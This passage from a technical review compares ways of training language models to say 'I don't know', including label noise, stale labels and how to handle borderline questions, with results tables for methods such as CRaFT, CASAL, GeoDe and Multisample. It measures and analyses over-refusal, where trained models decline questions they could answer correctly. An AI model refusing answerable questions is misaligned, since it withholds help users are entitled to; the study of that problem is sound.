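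CRaFT improved the score in every row, but in four of the five it gave fewer correct answers than correctness-only training. The gains came mainly from avoiding wrong answers, which is useful but does not reduce over-refusal. The gains also depend on how heavily the score penalizes wrong answers. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the score subtracts twice as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. With equal weights, CRaFT's lead would shrink from 2.7 points to 0.4.

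Selecting by certainty alone raised the share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 41.3% to 45.2% for Llama-2-7B and from 45.4% to 49.1% for Llama-3-8B. This fits the idea that conflicting targets cause refusals. But wrong answers increased too, and the score for Llama-3-8B fell from 18.8 to 12.8. Training apparently made that model answer more often without making it better at abstaining when it would be wrong.

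All the refusal-trained models learned from four unknown questions for every known one, so 80% of their targets were refusals. Because this proportion was the same for all of them, it cannot explain the differences between them, but it could explain part of the over-refusal they share.

The test prompt also contributed, because it included an instruction for the trained models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, while the original model got an ordinary question. When the untrained Llama-2-7B received the prompt that allowed refusals, its share of correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 54.0% to 37.0%. Correctness-only training raised that share to 41.3% with the same prompt.

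### Labels that go stale

A label describes the model before training, but training may change which questions the model can answer. If the model becomes able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know", the label is out of date. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict and consider it a second cause of over-refusal.

CRaFT detects such questions by running "rehearsal training" on examples the model already answers correctly and confidently, then measuring its accuracy again. Llama-3-8B's score rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had initially scored below 0.5. CRaFT excludes unknown questions whose scores rise.

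The 69% figure overstates how many labels became stale. A question's score on MMLU is the probability the model gives to the correct letter, and any increase counts, even from 0.20 to 0.21. Only about 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. Training that simply made the model less confident would produce a similar pattern, by pulling low probabilities up and high ones down. Counting the questions that crossed the threshold would be more informative.

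The share was much lower on TriviaQA. Of the 42,457 questions that started below 0.5, about 12% improved after rehearsal on 200, 1,000 or 3,000 examples, and 23% improved after rehearsal on 8,000. Each score comes from ten sampled answers, so some scores would rise by chance even if training changed nothing. The table gives the probability that a second set of ten answers contains more correct ones than the first, given that fewer than five of the first ten were correct.

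| Expected accuracy | Chance that the score rises |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 73% |

If a quarter of the low-scoring questions had an expected accuracy of 0.3 and the rest 0, resampling alone would raise the scores of about 12% of them. Resampling could therefore explain the whole effect seen with up to 3,000 rehearsal examples. It cannot explain the increase to 23%, because sampling noise does not depend on the number of rehearsal examples. Zhu and colleagues could measure this noise by sampling the untrained model twice and counting how many scores rise the second time.

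Resampling also affects which questions CRaFT removes, because a score that rises by chance in the second sample looks like improvement. As written, the algorithm keeps an unknown question only if its score falls. A score of zero cannot fall, so the rule would discard every question that the model never answers correctly. The diagram's caption gives a more sensible rule, which removes only questions whose scores rise.

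Labels are probably less likely to become outdated when the rule for "unknown" is very strict. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the questions that the original model had failed 170 times. A model has much more room to improve on questions labeled unknown after a single wrong answer.

Stale labels also affect evaluation. Zhu and colleagues object to the truthful rate because it scores the trained model's refusals using labels made for the original model. If training enabled the model to answer a question it previously couldn't, refusing that question would still count as correct.

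### Replacing answers with refusals

Gekhman and colleagues ran a small trial to see whether replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" would reduce the harm of training on them. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-M on 6,142 questions, half of them unknown, with either the reference answers or "I don't know" as targets for the unknown half. The table gives results at the best validation accuracy and after 50 passes through the data.

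| Targets for unknown questions | Stopping point | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Best validation | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" | Best validation | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| Reference answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

With refusals as training targets, accuracy on answered questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell by 6.7 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by 34.6 points, from 57.0% to 22.4%. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Accuracy on answered questions stayed the same with longer training, whereas the model trained on reference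 answers got worse.

These results support abstention training with carefully made labels, but they do not show how much the careful labeling mattered, because Gekhman and colleagues did not compare their labels with less accurate ones. They also tested only one model and one mix of known and unknown questions. The trained model refused 41% of the test questions, although only 33% were unknown under their rule. Some of the excess refusals may come from the training mix, in which half the targets were refusals.

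### Training with deliberate label errors

Researchers could measure the effect of mislabeled questions directly by adding a known number of errors to reliable labels, training a model to abstain using the altered labels, and comparing it with a model trained on the original ones. A literature search found no such experiment, so it is unclear how much over-refusal a given error rate causes, or whether wrong "known" labels do more harm than wrong "unknown" labels.

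In text classification, *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) replaced labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. For one of its methods, accuracy was only slightly lower with 20% of the labels wrong. Random errors in known and unknown labels might be similarly harmless, but a text's category usually depends on what the text says, and it may be much harder to tell from a question whether a model knows the answer.

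Errors that follow a pattern may have a different effect. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, classifiers given an extra option to abstain could learn to use it on inputs with a feature linked to unreliable labels. This protects the classifier from bad data, but in abstention training it could lead a language model to refuse a whole subject that the grader often gets wrong, such as dates.

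*AutoRefine* (2026) shows that wrong labels can also be hard to remove. It flipped 25% of the labels on two sets of code changes and had Claude Opus 4.8 set aside labels it considered unreliable. In the set where defects were often visible, the share of wrong labels fell only from 24.9% to 20.4%. The model set aside 13 of 24 good changes mislabeled as bad, but only 3 of 22 bad changes mislabeled as good. The study attributes this imbalance to the model's instructions, which favored keeping as many good changes as possible, even if some bad ones remained. It did not use the cleaned labels to train a model to abstain.

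## Whether to drop, keep or grade borderline questions

Suppose the model answers the Toledo question correctly six times out of ten. The developer can drop the question from training, keep it with whatever label the rule assigns, or give it a target that reflects the six-to-four split. Dropping it removes a label that could easily be wrong, but it also removes an example of what to do when the model is unsure.

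A wrong decision about whether the model should answer a borderline question does little harm by itself. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering a question with an expected accuracy of 0.55 earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 on average. Refusing ten such questions loses as many points, on average, as refusing one that the model always gets right. The developer's handling of borderline questions therefore matters mainly because training on them also changes how the model treats other questions.

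### Dropping questions by their answers

CASAL, the single-layer training method from Yang and colleagues, labels a question known if at least seven of ten answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong. It drops questions with four, five or six correct answers. If those questions were labeled unknown instead, a question with an expected accuracy of 0.7 would be labeled unknown 35% of the time. Dropping them reduces this to 1%, but leaves the question out 34% of the time.

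Few questions fall in the middle band. The published counts for Llama-3.1-8B imply that CASAL drops 7.4% of TriviaQA, 5.4% of PopQA and 3.1% of a set of questions about songs, films, cities and players. If expected accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, every tally from zero to ten would be equally common, and the rule would drop three of the eleven tallies, or 27% of the questions.

The share of questions dropped varies by subject. In PopQA, the rule drops 13% of the questions about someone's religion but less than 2% of those about birthplaces. There are only a few common religions, so guesses are probably right often enough to give many of the religion questions a middling score.

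To train its layer, CASAL averages the hidden states of the questions in each group. If *ā*<sub>u</sub> is the average for unknown questions and *ā*<sub>k</sub> the average for known ones, the target for an unknown question with hidden state *a* is

*a* + 4(*ā*<sub>u</sub> − *ā*<sub>k</sub>).

For a known question, the shift goes the other way. Random label errors have a limited effect on this shift. If a random share *e* of each group belonged in the other, the difference between the averages would be multiplied by 1 − 2*e* but would still point the same way, so 5% errors would make it 10% shorter. Each mislabeled question would still get a target on the wrong side, but clean labels would help this method less than one that learns a separate text for each question.

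The table shows results on questions from a different part of each dataset than the training questions.

| Test questions | Known: correct | Known: refused | Unknown: attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 95.8% | 7.9% | 50.7% |
| TriviaQA, after CASAL | 90.1% | 11.7% | 32.4% |
| PopQA, before training | 91.1% | 18.2% | 74.4% |
| PopQA, after CASAL | 84.3% | 19.1% | 23.4% |

CASAL greatly reduced attempts at unknown questions but lowered accuracy on known ones by six or seven percentage points. The "correct" and "refused" columns can add up to more than 100% because a response containing a phrase such as "difficult to" counts as a refusal even if it also gives the right answer. The last column counts every attempt as a hallucination, including correct ones. Borderline questions belong to neither group, so these scores don't measure how the trained model treats them.

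Yang and colleagues also varied the threshold from three to eight and found that CASAL still reduced hallucination well throughout this range. Under their algorithm, only thresholds of six or more drop any questions. The test therefore compares keeping borderline questions with dropping them, and suggests that the choice makes little difference to CASAL. The evidence is limited because the threshold also determines which questions count as known or unknown in the results. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues report that thresholds of five and six separated known from unknown questions less cleanly.

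A stricter filter keeps a question only if all ten answers are correct or all ten are wrong. For an expected accuracy of *p*, the chance of keeping the question is *p*<sup>10</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

| Expected accuracy | Kept by CASAL's rule | Kept if all ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 35% |
| 0.99 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The all-ten-agree filter almost never mislabels a question by sampling chance, but it discards about two thirds of the questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time. Few developers would call those questions borderline unless they wanted a very cautious model.

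The filter also means that one wrongly rejected answer removes a well-known question from the training set instead of getting it labeled unknown. But if the grader rejects all ten correct answers, as with the missing "Leo Messi" alias, the question is still labeled unknown.

### Dropping questions by the hidden state

An and colleagues decide which questions to drop from the model's hidden states. Their method, GeoDe, starts by having the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and grading each answer. It then trains a linear probe to predict from the hidden state **x** whether the answer was correct:

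probability of a correct answer = σ(**w**·**x** + *b*).

Here **w** is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. The probe gives a probability of 0.5 wherever **w**·**x** + *b* = 0. These points form a flat boundary called a hyperplane, and the distance from a hidden state to it is

*d* = |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖,

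where ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**.

In a toy example where the hidden state has two numbers, the probe has **w** = (3, 4) and *b* = −5, so ‖**w**‖ = 5. A question at (2, 0.5) gives 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, so it is 3/5 = 0.6 from the boundary and has a predicted probability of 0.95. A question at (1, 0.6) gives 3 + 2.4 − 5 = 0.4, so it is 0.08 from the boundary and has a probability of 0.60. Because ‖**w**‖ is the same for every question, ranking questions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by how close the probe's probability is to 0 or 1.

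GeoDe applies the probe to the roughly 77,600 remaining training questions and keeps the 25% farthest from the boundary. Questions on the known side keep the reference answer as their target, and those on the unknown side get "I don't know". One version uses the hidden state at the end of the question, and another uses the hidden state after the model has produced a greedy answer.

Each of the probe's training labels is based on one answer, so the training data contains the noise that the method is meant to remove. Random errors should largely average out over 10,000 questions, because a linear probe is too inflexible to memorize them. But the probe can learn a grader's systematic errors and place the affected questions on the unknown side, far from its boundary, where GeoDe will keep them.

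An and colleagues evaluate the trained model with a reliability score, the harmonic mean of one score for answering known questions correctly and another for refusing unknown questions. Each of these two scores is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For refusals, recall is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unknown questions. The table shows reliability scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

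| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter, state after question | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter, state after question | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter, state after question | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Farthest quarter, state after answer | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Nearest quarter, state after answer | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| Only questions on which all ten answers agree | 76.2 | 60.0 |
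| Random questions, labeled from one answer (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |

This report omits the answer-based version's scores for the middle quarter because the paper lists identical scores for an unfiltered method elsewhere, which may be a copying error.

Training on the farthest questions gave the best results in both versions. Only the version that reads the state after the question beat the all-ten-agree filter, although An and colleagues conclude that the filter is inferior to their method. The filter beat the answer-based version by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and tied with it on Natural Questions. The after-question version led the filter by only 1.4 and 1.6 points on the two datasets, and the paper does not report how much scores varied between training runs.

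GeoDe changes both the source of the labels and the choice of questions. The Probe-Tuning baseline helps separate the two effects because it uses the probe's labels without the distance filter. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, Probe-Tuning scored 73.3, below R-Tuning's 75.0, so the probe's labels alone lowered the score, but adding the filter raised it above R-Tuning's. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, R-Tuning scored 74.4, Probe-Tuning 75.7 and GeoDe 77.1, so the labels and the filter helped about equally.

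In the tenth of the data closest to the boundary, the probe's labels were little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6 (chance is 0.5). Yet a model trained on the nearest quarter scored only 4.4 points less than one trained on the farthest quarter. The untrained model scored 63.2 when its prompt allowed it to abstain. Training apparently produced most of its improvement even with very noisy labels, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that borderline questions are the main obstacle.

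The comparison between quarters may also be confounded, because selecting questions by distance doesn't keep the share of known questions constant. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labeled known. As this share rose, both correct and wrong answers became more common, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ. If the farthest and nearest quarters contained different shares of known questions, that difference could account for some of the gap between their scores.

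Any method that drops questions can change the share labeled known. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the model gets 40 right every time, 30 wrong every time and 30 right only sometimes. The all-ten-correct rule labels 40% known. After the all-ten-agree filter removes the 30 mixed questions, 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%, are labeled known. A model trained on the filtered data would probably refuse less often, even if the mixed questions had not harmed training.

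The amount of data that GeoDe keeps also affects the results. These are reliability scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Share of questions kept | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Training on only the most confident 6.25%, about 4,900 questions, gave worse results than training on the nearest quarter. An and colleagues attribute this to too little data, but the extreme questions may also be too easy to teach the model where to draw the line. A test with the same number of questions in each set could distinguish these explanations. The scores come from the test sets, so choosing 25% because it did best there would make GeoDe look slightly better than it would on new questions.

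In these tests, a question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly. For a borderline question, whether the model did so depends heavily on chance or on the exemplars in the prompt. The scoring also has no category for a correct answer to a question that the original model got wrong. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether dropping borderline training questions improves decisions on borderline test questions.

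### Keeping them

The best evidence for keeping borderline questions comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM 2-M on 6,142 questions from one SliCK category at a time, always with the reference answer as the target. The category closest to borderline is MaybeKnown, which contains questions the model answers correctly with greedy decoding under only some prompts. The table shows test accuracy at the best stopping point, both overall and for two of the categories, and overall test accuracy after 50 passes through the data.

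| Training questions | All | HighlyKnown | WeaklyKnown | All, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 12.1% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 95.0% | 8.6% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 6.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 98.0% | 14.1% | 41.8% |

A model trained on MaybeKnown questions scored 3.1 points higher than one trained on HighlyKnown questions. About 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown test questions, which make up 26% of the test set. Training on facts that the model recalls unreliably apparently helped it recall other such facts. A filter that keeps only questions the model answered correctly ten times would remove the MaybeKnown questions from training.

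The natural mix did just as well at the best stopping point, although only about a quarter of it was MaybeKnown. A training set therefore needs some of these questions, but they don't have to make up most of it. WeaklyKnown questions, which the model never got right with greedy decoding, may not be worth keeping. Training on them gave lower accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, and accuracy fell further with longer training.

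These results concern only answering, because no training target was a refusal and the scoring gave no credit for refusing. In abstention training, a model trained to answer MaybeKnown questions might also attempt more unknown ones, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment supports keeping borderline questions only when the training target is an answer. The all-ten-correct rule would instead assign a refusal to most MaybeKnown questions, which would train the model to decline questions about facts it can partly recall.

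Gekhman and colleagues' small trial with "I don't know" targets is somewhat more relevant to the dispute, since its known half could include MaybeKnown questions. The trial had no version without these questions, so it does not show whether including them helped or hurt.

### Grading them

A developer can avoid choosing between an answer and a refusal by making the target depend on the share of correct answers. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compared ways of doing this on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. (The first author is a different Yang from CASAL's.) They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model with three methods:

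- Absolute labels a question known if its share of correct answers reaches a threshold, and uses one correct response as the target. The main experiment set the threshold at 0.1, so one correct answer in ten was enough.
- Confidence uses the same labels but puts a statement of confidence before each answer, either as a number or in words.
- Multisample turns every sampled response into a separate training example and replaces each wrong response with a refusal.

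The Toledo question, with six correct answers out of ten, contributes the following to each training set. The last row shows the confidence predictor from Ni and colleagues.

| Method | Contribution to training |
|---|---|
| CASAL, or the all-ten-agree filter | Nothing |
| Absolute, threshold 0.1 | One answer: Punta Gorda |
| Confidence, as a number | One answer: about 60% confident, Punta Gorda |
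| Multisample | Six answers of Punta Gorda and four refusals |
| Ni and colleagues | The number 0.6 |

A model that exactly fits the Multisample targets reproduces the split in them, as it would with the conflicting labels that Kadavath and colleagues used. It therefore refuses 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding reduces this mixture to a single decision. If all six correct responses begin the same way, that opening has a probability of 0.6 and the model answers. If three begin with "Punta" and three with "The capital", each opening has a probability of only 0.3 and the model refuses. Under the condition for greedy refusals given earlier, the effective threshold is 0.5 when all correct responses open alike and 0.67 when the most common opening covers half of them. Multisample therefore still has a threshold, but it depends partly on wording and the developer doesn't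 choose it directly.

The study measures how often the trained model refuses questions. Prudence is roughly its refusal rate on questions the original model failed to answer correctly, and over-conservativeness is its refusal rate on questions the original model answered correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and (100 minus over-conservativeness). These are the TriviaQA results.

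| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, number | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence, words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Comparing Absolute with Confidence is more informative, because both use the same questions and the same known and unknown labels. Adding confidence in words raised prudence by 11 points, accuracy by two, and over-conservativeness by less than one. This is good evidence that graded targets contain useful information, although the added text might help in other ways, such as by giving the model extra tokens to process before answering.

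Multisample's lead is harder to interpret because its training data contains a larger share of refusals, which alone could make the model more cautious. Absolute assigns a refusal only when all ten answers are wrong, while Multisample also adds refusals for every question with a mixed result. A fairer test would compare Multisample with Absolute at a threshold of 0.5 or higher.

The honesty score also weights the two rates equally, even though the original model answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly. Per 100 questions, Multisample refused about 3.8 more of those the original model had answered correctly than Confidence in words did, and about 2.3 more of the rest. On these figures, Multisample is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

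The pattern was similar on an unambiguous subset of Natural Questions. Multisample had the highest honesty score, 70.2 compared with 68.7 for Confidence in words and 60.6 for Absolute. But it refused 24.4% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 13.6% for Confidence in words and 9.8% for Absolute.

Ni and colleagues' method, EliCal, trains the model to predict a confidence score *ĉ* rather than to produce refusals. It freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices and a linear layer that predicts *ĉ* from the hidden state at the end of the question. The model is trained first on agreement and then on correctness, and both stages minimize the squared difference between *ĉ* and the target.

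Squared error handles sampling noise well. If the target is the share of correct answers *k*/*n* and the expected accuracy is *p*, the average loss is

(*ĉ* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

The last term comes from sampling noise and does not depend on *ĉ*, so the best prediction is still *p*. For a question with an expected accuracy of 0.6, 20 samples could easily contain from 8 to 16 correct answers. These sampling errors raise the prediction as often as they lower it, but grading errors still bias the target.

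When EliCal was trained with correctness labels for all of its roughly 560,000 questions, its confidence scores were more than 17% better than those of the best method without training. It also did better than a version trained only on correctness labels when tested on MMLU, which was not in its training data. These results measure how well confidence tracks correctness. A developer who wants the model to refuse questions still has to choose a confidence cutoff, and the headline results don't show how many correct answers the model would withhold at a given cutoff.

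### Comparing the options

| Option | Data lost | Borderline questions at test time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop by answers (CASAL) | 3–7% in its datasets | No direct training; not scored | Ten graded answers per question |
| Drop by hidden state (GeoDe) | 75% | No direct training; scored by one answer | 10,000 graded answers, then one pass per question, plus an answer in one version |
| Keep with one label | None | Learns the threshold, with noisy labels | Same as the labeling rule |
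| Grade with mixed targets (Multisample) | None | Mixed when sampled; one choice under greedy decoding | Ten graded answers and ten training examples per question |
| Grade with a score (EliCal) | None | Depends on a cutoff chosen later | 21 answers per question, but as few as 1,000 questions with correctness labels |

Losing data matters less when questions are plentiful. With 640 training questions, CASAL matched or beat three standard methods trained on 12,800, so it can easily lose 7% of its data. GeoDe loses 75% of its questions but still has about 19,400. The loss would be more serious in a specialist field with only a few thousand questions, and An and colleagues' results with 6.25% of the data suggest that GeoDe could do badly there.

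Dropping borderline questions also gives the developer less control over the threshold. Suppose one developer wants the model to answer when its expected accuracy is above 0.5 and another wants 0.9. If both use the all-ten-agree filter, they get the same training set. The first model should answer a question with an expected accuracy of 0.7 and the second should refuse, but nothing in the data teaches them this difference. The developers would have to adjust the model's caution in another way, such as by changing the share of refusals.

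Keeping borderline questions gives the model examples on both sides of the threshold, although many of the labels near it will be wrong by chance. Grading preserves the most information, and a confidence score lets developers apply different cutoffs to the same trained model. That makes grading the most attractive option in principle, especially for a developer who does not yet know how much harm a wrong answer will do. Grading is less convenient if the model has to refuse in its own words without a separate confidence score.

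None of these studies compares all three options on the same model with the same questions. A decisive experiment would first sample a few hundred answers to each question, using varied prompts, to estimate the model's expected accuracy on it. Researchers would then label each question from ten separate answers and train one model for each option. They would replace any dropped questions with clear-cut ones and give every training set the same number of examples and the same share of refusals. Training another model after dropping the same number of questions at random would show whether it matters that the dropped questions are borderline.

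The researchers should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each range of expected accuracy. The effect could be hard to see in overall scores. If only 7% of test questions are borderline, reversing every decision on them would change the refusal rate by at most seven points. At that rate, TriviaQA's 11,313 test questions would include about 800 borderline ones, enough to detect a difference of roughly five points in how often two models refuse them.

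If dropping borderline questions improved decisions on the clear-cut ones, that would support An and colleagues' view that borderline questions blur the model's boundary. If it only reduced the number of correct answers to questions with an expected accuracy between 0.5 and 0.9, Gekhman and colleagues' finding about MaybeKnown questions would seem to apply to abstention training too. Grading would be the best choice if a single model came close to the best results at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.9.
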